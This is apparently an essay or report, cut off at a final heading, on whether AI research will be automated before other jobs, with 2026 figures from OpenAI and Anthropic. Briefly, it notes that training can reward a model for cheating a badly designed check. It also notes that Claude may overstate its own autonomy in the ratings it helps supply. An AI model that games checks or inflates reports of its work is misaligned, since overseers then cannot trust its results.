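Much of AI's recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. The model makes many attempts at a problem whose solutions a computer can check, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests, and the training process adjusts the model to produce more attempts like the successful ones. Nobody has to show the model a solution, so it can become better at these problems than the people who set them.

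Parts of AI research suit this method very well. A computer can quickly score a task like the speed test that Anthropic gives each new version of Claude, and the company can create thousands of similar problems. Chan and colleagues contrast this with biology, where feedback may have to come from slow, noisy or expensive physical experiments.

Quick checks also make an unreliable agent useful. An agent that succeeds one time in ten has a 96% chance of at least one success in thirty independent attempts, and the check shows which one worked. The same success rate would be unacceptable in surgery, where failed attempts can harm patients.

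Feedback gets slower and noisier as researchers get closer to testing whether a change will improve the company's next big model. A core training run can take three months or more, and nobody outside the companies knows how well small experiments predict the result. A company that did such runs back to back would get about four results a year, far too few to train an AI by trial and error.

AI researchers find it harder to define "better" than they used to. Zhengdong Wang, a Google DeepMind researcher quoted in Inference Magazine, recalls that a chess program was better if it won more games. Researchers now have to choose a test that stands in for general ability. Wang half-seriously suggests that they are doing AI research only when they choose the test, and that the rest of the time they are just improving a number.

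Training on a stand-in measure can also teach a model to cheat. Clark points out in *Automating AI Research* (May 2026) that cheating is sometimes the best way to pass a badly designed check, and training then rewards it.

In the economic model of *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a task is ready for automation only if an AI can do it cheaply and a person can cheaply verify the output, and verification becomes extremely expensive when results take a long time to appear. But firms in the model still have a reason to use agents on such tasks without affordable oversight. Poor feedback might then make automated research riskier without delaying it much.

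Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's ratings show the same divide between kinds of work. Payroll clerks, whose output is easy to check, score 75. Physicists, biochemists and medical scientists are among the jobs where a language model saves a lot of time but is hard to train, because the output is hard to verify or the setting is hard to simulate. AI research contains tasks of both kinds, so clear measures of success are a good reason to expect early automation of performance engineering, but not of decisions about what to try next.

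### Rivals and records

A company that automates its research before its rivals might improve its models faster and charge more for them. Every frontier company fears that a rival will get there first, so all of them put good staff and scarce chips into automating research.

The advantage may not last long. Anthropic and Meta released competitors to GPT-4 four months after OpenAI launched it in 2023, though Inference Magazine admits that these models may not have matched GPT-4. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. A short lead earns a company less money to pay for its next model. But a company with a short lead also soon loses its customers if it stops improving, so I don't expect short leads to weaken the race much.

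However, competition could delay the last steps of automation. If a company hands its big decisions to AI agents too early, their ideas may be worse than those of a rival's human staff, and the company might not find out for months.

Frontier companies also have the material for training an AI researcher. They keep records of every change to their code, the results of their experiments and much of the discussion about them. The people who design the training are experts in AI research, so they can tell good work from bad. To train an AI accountant, the same company has to buy data and hire accountants to judge the results.

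In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) show how such a head start could grow. In their economic model, work produces data as a by-product, and the data makes machines better at that kind of work. Firms then give machines more of that work, which produces more data. Data from one task can also help with similar tasks. If data from a small group of tasks is very useful within the group but much less useful in the rest of the economy, machines can take over those tasks quickly while people still do most other work.

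Farboodi and colleagues don't claim that AI research is such a group, and they derive their result from theory without estimating the size of the effect. The result fits coding well, since AI systems now produce a great deal of code for companies to learn from, but it fits decisions about core training runs badly because each company makes so few of them.

### Staff who automate their own job

*AI development as the first fully-automated job*, a LessWrong post, argues that workers' attitudes to automation are another reason AI research could be automated early. Current methods need a lot of data from each field, and people in other fields may fear for their jobs and stall for as long as possible. People who work in AI accept that risk and automate whatever they can, and they know their own job best. The writer used to share the old view that AI development would be the last job automated.

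Meta's attempt in 2026 to train AI models on its employees' computer use complicates this picture. In April the company announced a tool that would record their keystrokes and mouse clicks. In May, TNW (2026) reported that staff at several US offices had found flyers calling the program an "Employee Data Extraction Factory". *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reported that more than 1,500 people had signed a petition by early June, and that Meta had begun to let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes or ask for an exemption. In September Meta suspended the program after a leak exposed the collected data inside the company, according to *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Business Standard, 2026).

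Staff at an AI company can resist too, as they did at Meta. But Meta wanted examples of everyday computer use, and much of the anger was about surveillance, so the episode is weak evidence about whether AI researchers would refuse to automate research. AI researchers also produce much of the useful data, such as code changes and experiment logs, without any new recording.

The other half of the argument, that workers elsewhere will hold back data, is probably overstated for office jobs. A call center already owns its call recordings and a law firm owns its case files, so the employer can hand them over even if staff object. Workers have more power when their knowledge hasn't been recorded.

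### No outside approval

A frontier company can use AI in its own research without having to persuade a customer, and a research manager can often make the decision alone. By contrast, a company selling an AI loan officer has to convince a bank, which has to satisfy its lawyers and its regulator. Having fewer people to convince speeds up adoption, but it doesn't make the AI more capable.

Few laws cover the use of AI in AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, existing mandatory reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI in a company's own research or don't specify what the company should measure. Companies have their own safety rules, some of which *Measuring AI R&D Automation* describes. OpenAI tracks whether its models can improve AI, and its "High" threshold is a model that helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would. Google DeepMind recommends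 high security for models that could greatly speed up AI development. Such rules could slow a company down, but the company can change them.

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring outside tests before a company uses a new model internally, placing auditors inside companies, and limiting how much AI capabilities may grow in a given period. Any of these measures would remove part of AI research's head start.

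### What a researcher costs

Early agents may be expensive to run, in which case they would be worth using first where they replace highly paid people. In a hypothetical example, an agent can do a day's work as well as either an AI researcher who earns $1 million a year or an office worker who earns $100,000. Over 230 working days, the researcher earns $4,348 a day and the office worker earns $435.

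| Cost of an agent for a day | Saved by replacing a researcher | Saved by replacing an office worker |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $3,348 | Loses $565 |
| $400 | $3,948 | $35 |
| $100 | $4,248 | $335 |

If an AI agent costs $1,000 a day, replacing the researcher saves money but replacing the office worker does not. At $400 a day, the agent is slightly cheaper than the office worker, and at $100 it saves 77% of the office worker's pay. At that point, cost no longer determines which job is automated first, although replacing a researcher still saves more per person.

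The change could happen quickly. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a model at a fixed level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the ability. Even at the 9-fold rate, the $1,000 agent would cost less than the office worker within five months. The effect would last longer if companies kept switching to newer and more expensive models, or if chips were so scarce that agents went only to the highest bidders.

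Salaries are also a small part of a frontier company's costs. Inference Magazine puts them at a few hundred thousand to a few million dollars per researcher, compared with billions for the chips that run experiments. An agent that helped the company learn more from those experiments would be worth much more than the salary it saved.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found no clear relationship between an occupation's average pay and its score for how easily AI could learn it. They also point out that a company pays a fixed cost to build a practice environment for each task, so the task has to be common enough to earn the money back. That favors automating payroll, which every employer has to do, over automating AI research.

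### Clark's case for patient engineering

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that AI can automate AI research without being especially creative. *Automating AI Research* describes the work as mostly like building with Lego, rather than like discovering general relativity. Researchers take a system that works, make some part of it bigger, see what breaks, fix it and scale it up again. Much of the rest is running the same experiment with different settings, which a computer can choose.

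In Clark's account, new ideas such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, matter but are rare. Clark describes most of the work between them as "unglamorous 'meat and potatoes' engineering". AI has become very good at that engineering, as Clark shows with a long list of benchmark results. Clark concludes that even a fairly uncreative AI could improve itself, though more slowly than one with original ideas.

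Clark estimates a 60% or higher chance of AI research with no human involved by the end of 2028, and a 30% chance for 2027. This means a frontier model could train its own successor without help, which is a demanding standard, though the model doesn't have to be cheaper than people. If this hasn't happened by the end of 2028, Clark would conclude that the current approach has some fundamental flaw that people will have to fix.

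Chan and colleagues arrive at a similar date using a different method. The length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people, has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continues, by mid-2028 AI will be able to do AI research projects that take people months. They call the extrapolation tentative, and a months-long project is smaller than a whole research program.

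Clark expected no more than an even chance in 2027 because AI had not yet shown much creativity. That reason looks weaker now. In October 2026, in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, Clark listed the Navier–Stokes result among several mathematical problems where AI had often supplied the core insights. But mathematics may be a special case, as Clark warned in May, because a proof is much easier to check than a research direction.

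I think the larger weakness is the inference from effort to progress. Engineering may fill most of the hours while a few ideas account for much of the improvement. And if the field advances mainly by scaling up, it needs more chips each time, which an automated engineer can't produce by writing code. Clark's picture therefore supports early automation of the work better than it supports a sudden acceleration afterward.

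### Whether research is the best thing to automate

Erdil and Barnett doubt that companies have the strongest incentive to automate research. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they estimate that research and development of every kind accounts for about 20% of the growth in American output per hour of work since 1988. That is about 0.4 percentage points of the roughly 1.9% annual growth, split evenly between private and public research. Investment in equipment and other capital accounts for about half of the growth, and the rest comes from things like better management and learning on the job.

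A firm that owns research collects only part of the benefit, because other firms copy the results or build on them. In the United States, the market for ordinary labor is about 20 times as large as the market for research labor.

Erdil and Barnett compare the economic effects of labor and research using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which output grows when one input grows by 1%. It is about 0.6 for labor, and they estimate roughly 0.12 for research. Doubling labor while everything else stays the same would then raise output by 52%, and doubling research would raise it by 9%. They concede that some economists' estimates imply an elasticity of 0.3 for research, which would mean that doubling research raises output by 23%. In either case they expect AI companies to earn more from agents that do ordinary office work than from models that help scientists.

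These figures cover all research, including drugs, cars and farm chemicals, so their average may be a poor guide to what companies earn from AI research. A frontier company that improves its own model can use the result the same week in every product it sells. Erdil and Barnett's point about copying still applies, because the company loses part of the benefit when rivals catch up.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* suggested that a company that pays researchers to automate one narrow task gives up the chance to build, say, 100,000 artificial researchers who could automate 100,000 tasks. If that is right, the huge market for ordinary labor is a reason to automate AI research first, because automated researchers would be the quickest way to enter that market. This argument assumes that the automated researchers could get the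 data they need about all those other jobs.

In the same discussion, Barnett narrowed the claim, saying that automating research alone would raise output by much less than automating labor broadly. That can be true even if AI research is automated first, because the size of a market affects how much a company could earn there but doesn't determine which job its models will be able to do first.

Companies are trying to automate both AI research and ordinary white-collar work. OpenAI set a deadline for building an automated research intern, and Clark mentions a startup, Recursive Superintelligence, that raised $500 million to automate AI research. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink describe other startups that build simulated offices, with an email inbox and a web browser, where agents can practice white-collar jobs. Investors have put enough money into automating AI research that a lack of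 incentive is unlikely to hold it back. Erdil and Barnett separately argue for a late date because a complete researcher needs such a wide range of abilities that an AI with all of them could already do most other jobs.

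## The argument that research needs the broadest abilities

People who expect AI to automate research early often picture research as reasoning: forming hypotheses, analyzing data, writing code and doing mathematics. Current models are strong at all of these, so research should be among the first jobs they take over. In their essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett call the expected sequence "first automate science, then automate everything else", and they reject it. Their argument runs as follows:

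1. Most of a researcher's tasks need more than reasoning. Researchers also operate software, coordinate with colleagues, keep complicated projects on course for months, and often handle physical things.
2. An AI can replace a researcher only when it has all of these abilities at a high level.
3. More routine jobs need fewer of these abilities, or need them at a lower level.
4. So before AI can fully replace researchers, it will already have taken over a large share of ordinary work.

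The argument is about the whole job of research, so AI could still do the reasoning parts much sooner. It also doesn't depend on what companies want. If Erdil and Barnett are right, a company that put all its money into automating research would still have an AI that could do most other jobs before it had one that could do research.

Proponents of this argument give evidence that research needs more than reasoning. They give no evidence that routine jobs need fewer abilities than research does, although their predicted order of automation depends on it.

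### Fourteen tasks of a medical scientist

Erdil and Barnett took the 14 tasks that O*NET lists for medical scientists and guessed, for each one, whether someone could do it with language, logic and mathematics alone. They answered yes for six: standardizing drug dosages, teaching, writing journal articles, writing grant applications, advising physicians, and conferring with health departments and industry. Only one of the five most important tasks, standardizing drug dosages, got a yes. Weighting the tasks by O*NET's importance scores lowers the share that got a yes only slightly, from 43% to 40%.

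Some of the labels could go either way. Conferring with health departments counts as reasoning alone, though the Epoch AI essay elsewhere treats coordination with other people as a separate ability. Developing research methods and analyzing the data counts as needing more than reasoning, though models are good at data analysis. If two of the eight tasks labeled as needing more than reasoning were relabeled, most of the job would count as reasoning.

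Medical scientists are also a poor stand-in for AI researchers. The table loosely pairs six of the eight tasks that got a no with the closest task in AI research.

| Medical scientist | Closest task in AI research | Physical work in the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Handle toxic materials safely | None | None |
| Prepare and analyze tissue samples | Clean and inspect training data | None |
| Use electron microscopes and similar equipment | Run training jobs on a cluster of chips | Only repairs to the hardware |
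| Evaluate the effects of drugs and microorganisms | Test what a change does to a model | None |
| Plan and direct studies of disease | Choose and design experiments | None |
| Investigate the causes of disease | Work out why a model fails | None |

Almost all the physical work disappears. The last two rows stay difficult for other reasons, and they match choosing a direction and explaining results, the two areas that Owen's interviewees expected AI to automate late. So the list supports the claim that a few of an AI researcher's tasks need much more than current models have, which is narrower than Erdil and Barnett's claim.

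Erdil and Barnett also used GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, to sort the tasks of 12 research occupations into three classes: those that need only abstract reasoning, those that need complex computer use but no physical presence, and those that need physical presence. They concluded that much of research involves physical handling and "advanced agency", the ability to pursue a goal through many steps without help. These classes are better than the yes-or-no labels because they separate computer use from physical presence, and AI research needs only the first. But the labels come from one model and are based on short job descriptions. Complex computer use is also a smaller obstacle to automation than it was in early 2025, since agents now write most of the code at frontier companies and run many of the experiments.

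In Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil describes how this kind of forecast goes out of date. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne predicted which jobs computers would take over, assuming that programmers had to plan explicitly for every contingency. That assumption failed when later systems learned from data instead. A list of tasks that need "more than reasoning" could go out of date in the same way if training gives models the missing abilities in an unexpected order.

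### Whether an AI researcher could do the other jobs

Even if AI research needs a wide range of abilities, an AI with those abilities could do most other jobs only if they included everything those jobs need.

A call-center agent has to understand angry or vague callers, apply the company's rules, and notice when somebody is lying to get a refund. AI research needs almost none of these skills. But a call lasts minutes and the next one starts afresh, so the agent doesn't need to keep a project coherent for months, as a researcher does. A company can train an AI for call-center work without giving it any research ability. The order Erdil and Barnett predict could therefore hold for this job even though research doesn't require its skills.

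Accounting has more in common with research. An accountant works through long documents, uses several programs, and follows a client's affairs from one year to the next. An AI that could manage a research project for months could probably keep a client's records in order, but it might still make too many mistakes. An AI researcher can try an idea thirty times and keep the version that scores best, while an accountant files one tax return. If it contains a mistake, the tax office may not find it until two years later. Much of what the accountant knows, such as why a large payment in March is harmless, exists only in the client's emails and memory. An AI trained on a frontier company's code and experiments would have to learn it on the job.

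Plumbing has almost nothing in common with AI research. A plumber works by touch in cramped spaces, and an AI that had automated all of AI research would still have no hands. An AI medical scientist that could prepare tissue samples would have at least some of a plumber's dexterity. By using medical scientists as their example, Erdil and Barnett make research look harder to automate than AI research is, and make the resulting AI look more versatile than an automated AI researcher would be. For AI research, their argument can cover only jobs that people do at a computer.

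Data on how people use AI fit this grouping. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) matched 200,000 anonymized conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot to the work activities listed in O*NET. The most common and most successful uses involved creating, processing and communicating information, and both research and accounting consist largely of such work. However, people rarely ask a chatbot to do physical work, so these conversations provide little evidence about plumbing.

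AI's uneven abilities, which may show up even within a single job, weaken the argument further. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time at fairly difficult software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, as long as the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. It also puts the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 at a little below 30%, up from about 15%. If an AI can finish a years-long software task but not do a researcher's whole job, we can't use a single scale of ability to predict which other jobs it can do.

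An AI could be excellent at AI research and bad at accounting, or the reverse, so the order in which AI automates them depends partly on what companies train their models to do. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a supply chain of firms that build practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel argues that if models will soon learn on the job, this training is pointless, and if they won't, AI that can do everything people can isn't close. A model that learned on the job as a person does could pick up accounting as readily as AI research, so Erdil and Barnett's claim would be nearly true for office work. If companies have to train each skill separately, they could produce an AI researcher that can't do an accountant's job.

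### The tasks that may come last in every office job

Erdil and Barnett later made a version of the argument that doesn't depend on laboratory work. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *How to fully automate software engineering*, suggest that software engineering may be both one of the first and one of the last white-collar jobs to be automated. They expected AI to write the vast majority of code soon, which has since happened at frontier companies, but they didn't expect this to eliminate most engineering jobs.

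Their reason comes from the history of software engineering. Compilers, which turn readable code into machine instructions, took over nearly all the writing of machine code long ago. In 2000, a web developer needed a large amount of custom code to make a page keep loading as the reader scrolled. By 2025, a developer could often do this with a single line. The number of software engineers still grew over those 25 years. As writing code took less time, engineers spent more time deciding what to build, testing it and coordinating with other teams.

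These other tasks are hard to train because a computer can't easily score whether an agent understood a customer who didn't know exactly what they wanted, whether code will be easy to maintain in three years, or whether an early design choice will cause trouble later. Erdil and colleagues conclude that full automation requires a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that can replace a person flexibly in any remote job. They expect AI to have taken over a large share of other white-collar work by the time such an AI exists.

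Task lists also leave out some of what a project requires. Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* points to high-level skills that people apply throughout the day. For example, an engineer may notice halfway through a job that the colleague who asked for it has misunderstood the problem. A task list would not include noticing this, so an agent could complete every item and still deliver something useless.

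For AI research, the equivalent skills are choosing problems, judging whether a result is real, and carrying a project through months of surprises. Other office jobs need them too. An auditor decides which odd entries in the accounts to investigate, and a lawyer judges whether a witness's explanation is good enough and keeps a case on course for a year. If all these tasks depend on one general ability that models lack, AI research, auditing and law may become fully automatable at about the same time.

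I find this the most persuasive form of the late view, but it only suggests that AI research will be automated at about the same time as other demanding office jobs. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, similarly argues that automating AI research shouldn't be much easier than automating remote work in general. Jobs made of short, separate episodes, such as customer support, could still be automated earlier. AI research could also be automated before other demanding office jobs, because researchers can sometimes replace judgement with many automated trials, whereas an auditor can't test an explanation by running the company's year again.

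One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the Epoch AI essay objected that human limits slow both research and the adoption of its results, since people can keep only about ten things in mind, think hard for only a few hours a day, and take some 28 years to become scientists. In this commenter's view, AI could remove these limits, and any job that AI took over before research would be automated rather poorly. Another commenter asked whether ending aging and disease wouldn't be worth more than broad automation. Barnett replied that technological progress also depends on infrastructure, tools and other labor, so progress can be very valuable even if research alone is worth less than broad automation. His reply is about the value of automated research, which Erdil and Barnett discuss at length, and doesn't address when AI will be able to do it.

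### Moravec's paradox

Erdil's wider view rests on Moravec's paradox. In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) explains the paradox through the limited size of the genome. Storing the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would take about 100 terabytes, while the human genome holds about 400 megabytes. Evolution therefore can't have written skills into the brain connection by connection, and could only shape the brain's overall design and how it learns. For abilities that are old and strongly affected survival, such as seeing and grasping, evolution had time to make the brain's methods extremely good, so AI struggles to match them. Abstract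 reasoning is recent, and evolution has done little to improve it.

This account can also help predict which tasks AI will automate first. People differ little in abilities that evolution has heavily optimized. The fastest marathon takes about two hours, and walking one takes about nine. But a chess beginner given 4.5 times as much thinking time as the world champion would still lose. So a large gap between ordinary and outstanding performers suggests early automation, though Erdil treats it as one signal among many.

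On this basis Erdil expected AI to take over the abstract reasoning parts of AI research relatively early, along with software engineering, novel writing and parts of senior management. Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would come later. This list mostly concerns parts of jobs, while his essay with Barnett concerns whole jobs, so the two conflict less than they seem to. The late view can still hold if plumbers and mechanics are harder to automate than research, but then the "large share" of workers that AI replaces before researchers has to come mainly from other occupations.

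Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, disputes Moravec's paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology. He points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. AI researchers ignore the many tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as measuring the brightness of an image, and those that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. That leaves only tasks on which people and computers differ, so the paradox appears to hold. It also failed to predict the dramatic improvement around 2012 in computer vision, long a standard example of a hard problem.

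Narayanan also doubts that abstract reasoning exists as a separate skill. Programs reasoned well in closed domains with fixed rules, such as chess, but broke down in open-ended ones, where people rely on common sense. If that is right, Erdil and Barnett's labels for the 14 medical tasks may not measure a real skill. Narayanan's view still suggests that much of research will be automated late, because there is no fast and accurate way to check a legal argument or an open-ended research judgement. The mathematical results of 2026 don't count strongly against this, since a computer can check a proof.

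### Two timelines from one argument

In *AI Timelines*, a discussion published in 2023, Erdil gave a median of 40 years until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Cotra gave 13 years, and Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave 4. By April 2025, Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years, with around a 30% chance of it happening within ten.

One of Erdil's two routes to that number compares the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue with the earnings of people who could work remotely. Erdil estimates that these people earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide. Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its long-run exponential rate. Since early 2023, however, its annualized revenue had risen by a steady $20 billion each quarter, so its percentage growth rate was falling. Erdil therefore expected a slowdown and a later date.

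The other argument uses Moravec's paradox. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than 10 times faster at the kind of online research OpenAI's Deep Research agent does. Erdil expects this advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on tasks closer to what the brain does best, until AI needs about as much computing power as the people it replaces. On Erdil's figures, in 20 years $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains.

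That calculation is for all remote work, and running AI researchers would take far less computing power. Erdil puts one brain at 10^15 operations per second, so 10,000 artificial researchers would need 10^19. Nvidia's data-center chips could already do about 4 × 10^21 at the end of 2024, 400 times as much. Even if AI researchers used as much computing power as human brains, running them wouldn't have to wait for 20 years of investment. The argument that AI research will be automated late therefore depends on the difficulty of the work and on the computing power needed for experiments.

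Barnett shares the breadth argument but expects faster progress than Erdil does. In the March 2025 podcast episode *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*, Barnett expected economic growth to pass 5% a year in about 10 to 15 years, and Erdil expected it in 30 to 35. Barnett reasoned that AI had mastered games, then language, then much of mathematics, and that perhaps only one or two major abilities remained, such as agency. Erdil replied that computing power for AI had grown about a billionfold over the previous decade and couldn't keep growing that fast. He added that another thousandfold increase might solve only one more problem, and that new problems tended to appear whenever an old one was solved.

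Erdil and Barnett also interpreted the same failures differently. In a test devised by Colin Fraser, a password is hidden in one of ten files. Opening a file costs $1 and finding the password pays $3. Searching until you find it costs more than $5 on average, so it is best not to start, but the models of the time searched anyway and lost money. Erdil took this as a sign of a deep gap in common sense, while Barnett thought more training might soon fix such errors. These results are weak evidence about models released since, and agents that now finish software tasks lasting a day or more lend some support to Barnett's view.

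Even if AI takes over many other jobs before AI research, that order doesn't determine when AI research is automated. It could still happen by around 2040 on Barnett's timeline, but would take decades longer on Erdil's.

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu left Epoch AI in 2025 to found Mechanize, which sells simulated workplaces to frontier AI companies for training their models. The company aims to automate all valuable work eventually, but it began with software engineering. Its founders attribute the models' poor performance outside the tasks they train on to a lack of varied practice, which they think richer simulations can fix. If they succeed, they will speed up some of the tasks in AI research well before most other jobs, as their own account of software engineering implies.

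FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts forecasts by Erdil and 14 other people and groups. Kokotajlo and several others moved their dates later during 2025, but everyone on the chart who updated between January and April 2026 moved theirs earlier.

### Late because adoption is slow

Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor expect slow change even where models are capable. In their June 2026 essay *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, the opening of which is quoted on a programmer's blog (Willison 2026), they argue that the evidence is already strong enough to reject the idea that AI replaces a profession once its capabilities pass some threshold. They chose software engineering because it seems unusually exposed to AI. In *Could AI slow science?*, they also question the common view that science will speed up greatly as researchers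 adopt AI at every step.

Much of the case in AI as Normal Technology rests on how long useful technologies take to spread. Factories took 40 years to replace steam power with electricity, and Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years before the public debate about them caught up. Frontier companies fit this pattern poorly because they start using their own models so quickly. The shortage of quick, reliable feedback is a better reason to expect AI research to be automated late, because it affects a company choosing its next core training run as much as a lawyer choosing an argument.

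## How much of the work AI does inside the leading companies

AI wrote a few percent of the code that Anthropic accepted into its codebase in January 2025 and over 80% by May 2026. Pistillo and colleagues put the share at more than 90% for November. This shift took less than two years, whereas factories took decades to adopt electricity.

Code is the easiest part of research to count, but counting it shows little about who does the rest. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to publish measurements of things that are harder to count, such as how often an agent finishes a task without help. Each company uses its own method, so comparing their percentages means little.

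### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an AI research intern by September 2026 that works under human direction on tasks of up to a few days. By March 2028 it wants an automated AI researcher that would also set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built the intern, it published some of the measurements behind the claim. By mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, its agents had run for fewer hours than its people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that OpenAI adds up the running time of all agents, including those launched by other agents, and divides by eight hours. The average researcher therefore had almost 25 hours of agent time for each eight-hour day. An agent that is stuck for three hours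 adds as much to this figure as one that spends three hours solving the problem.

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI also rose, and in August it was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. Use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, increased too, but the company also had many more chips than in 2025, so the number of experiments might have risen anyway.

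Changes in how OpenAI's researchers get help are a smaller but more convincing piece of evidence. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions went instead. Agents clearly now give help that colleagues used to give, although this is only one task.

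OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, leaving out cases where the outcome was unclear. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had to step in at least once. Those tasks are also shorter than the "few days" in OpenAI's definition of an intern, so they are weak evidence that agents can do the longest work the definition covers.

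### Which tasks OpenAI's agents finish alone

In November, OpenAI published a second report that measures agent use, how researchers work, and results such as code and experiments. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help.

| Task | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
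| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs | No earlier figure | 79% (August to mid-October) |
| Writing code to run models for users | No earlier figure | 25% (August to mid-October) |

In October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. The kind of task mattered even more than the length. Agents were about three times as likely to succeed at monitoring a training run as at writing inference code, the weak spot described earlier in the discussion of lagging tasks.

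The percentages cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over. Suppose a team has 100 tasks of two to four hours and gives 40 of them to agents. At a success rate of 46%, agents finish about 18 without help. If the team learns to hand over only the 20 easiest, the success rate might rise to 80% while the number of finished tasks falls to 16. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents between March and October. On the other hand, an agent that needs one correction counts as a failure, even if it saved the researcher most of a day.

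OpenAI's spending on agents rose quickly too. At the prices it charges outside customers, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, up from a little over $600 in mid-August, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day. The median is more than half of what a researcher on $1 million a year earns per working day. Running its own models probably costs OpenAI less than the list price, and part of the rise came from researchers switching to more expensive models.

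OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. If output were proportional to headcount, agents would have to make each person about 1.7 times as productive for a team of six with agents to match a team of ten without them. Output usually grows more slowly than headcount, so the implied gain is probably smaller. Respondents were less willing to give up computing power than colleagues, which fits the view that frontier companies are shorter of computing power than of researchers.

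The interviewees in the same report were less enthusiastic. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes complaints about "AI slop" and agents' poor research judgement. For GPT-6 Astra, interviewees credited people with the ideas they discussed, but they said Codex had helped produce key insights for pretraining its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas for long. These accounts concern an important part of model development, but they come from a few interviews and don't separate the agent's contribution from that of the people directing it.

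### Anthropic's six levels

Anthropic rates its research work on Epoch AI's proposed scale from 0 to 5. For August 2026, it reported more than 90% of the work at level 3 or above, including 26% at level 4. Subtracting the 26% leaves more than 64% at level 3.

| Level | Who does the work | Share of Anthropic's research work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People, with no useful help from AI | Under 10% for levels 0 to 2 together |
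| 1 | People, who occasionally look something up with AI | |
| 2 | Mostly people, with AI assisting | |
| 3, "AI collaborates" | AI does large chunks under close direction, and people make the decisions and join up the pieces | Over 64% |
| 4, "AI leads" | AI does most of the task from a broad request, and people correct and approve | 26% |
| 5 | AI, with little or no human involvement | None |

In one level 4 case, Claude found why a data pipeline had broken, repaired it, tested the repair, and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. At level 3, the engineer would have suggested where to look and made the decisions along the way.

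The share at level 4 was about 1% early in the year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* dates that figure to March, while Pistillo and colleagues and The Rundown AI date it to February. Either way, the share rose by about 25 percentage points in half a year or less.

Anthropic weights each task by the working time people put into it, which is better than simply counting tasks. But such weights can mislead when AI takes over a task completely. If monitoring training runs used to take 10% of people's time and now takes 1%, its weight in the index will fall to a tenth of what it was, unless Anthropic estimates how long people would have needed without AI.

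Claude also supplies some of the ratings. It may overstate how independently it worked, or miss an in-person conversation where an engineer worked out what to ask for. Such bias is less likely to explain the rapid rise than the level, since a constant bias would affect both dates. A newer Claude might rate differently from an older one, though, so the bias may not be constant.

Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, according to a company figure that Pistillo and colleagues quote. In one Anthropic project, agents designed all the experiments, and people's only important contribution was setting the direction. Anthropic nevertheless writes "We are not there yet" about AI that designs and develops its own successor without human help.

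### Google's broader description

Google has published less detail. About half of its new code was AI-generated early in 2026, according to an Alphabet figure quoted in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. That figure covers much more than AI research, including work on search, advertising and many other products. Google also reports using AI, to a varying extent, in nearly all of its coding, its technical design and its "research ideation". That description would fit both a researcher who asks for a list of ideas and ignores it and one who hands a whole experiment to an agent. Google's use could therefore be anywhere between level 1 and level 4.

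### Why a share of code is not a share of progress

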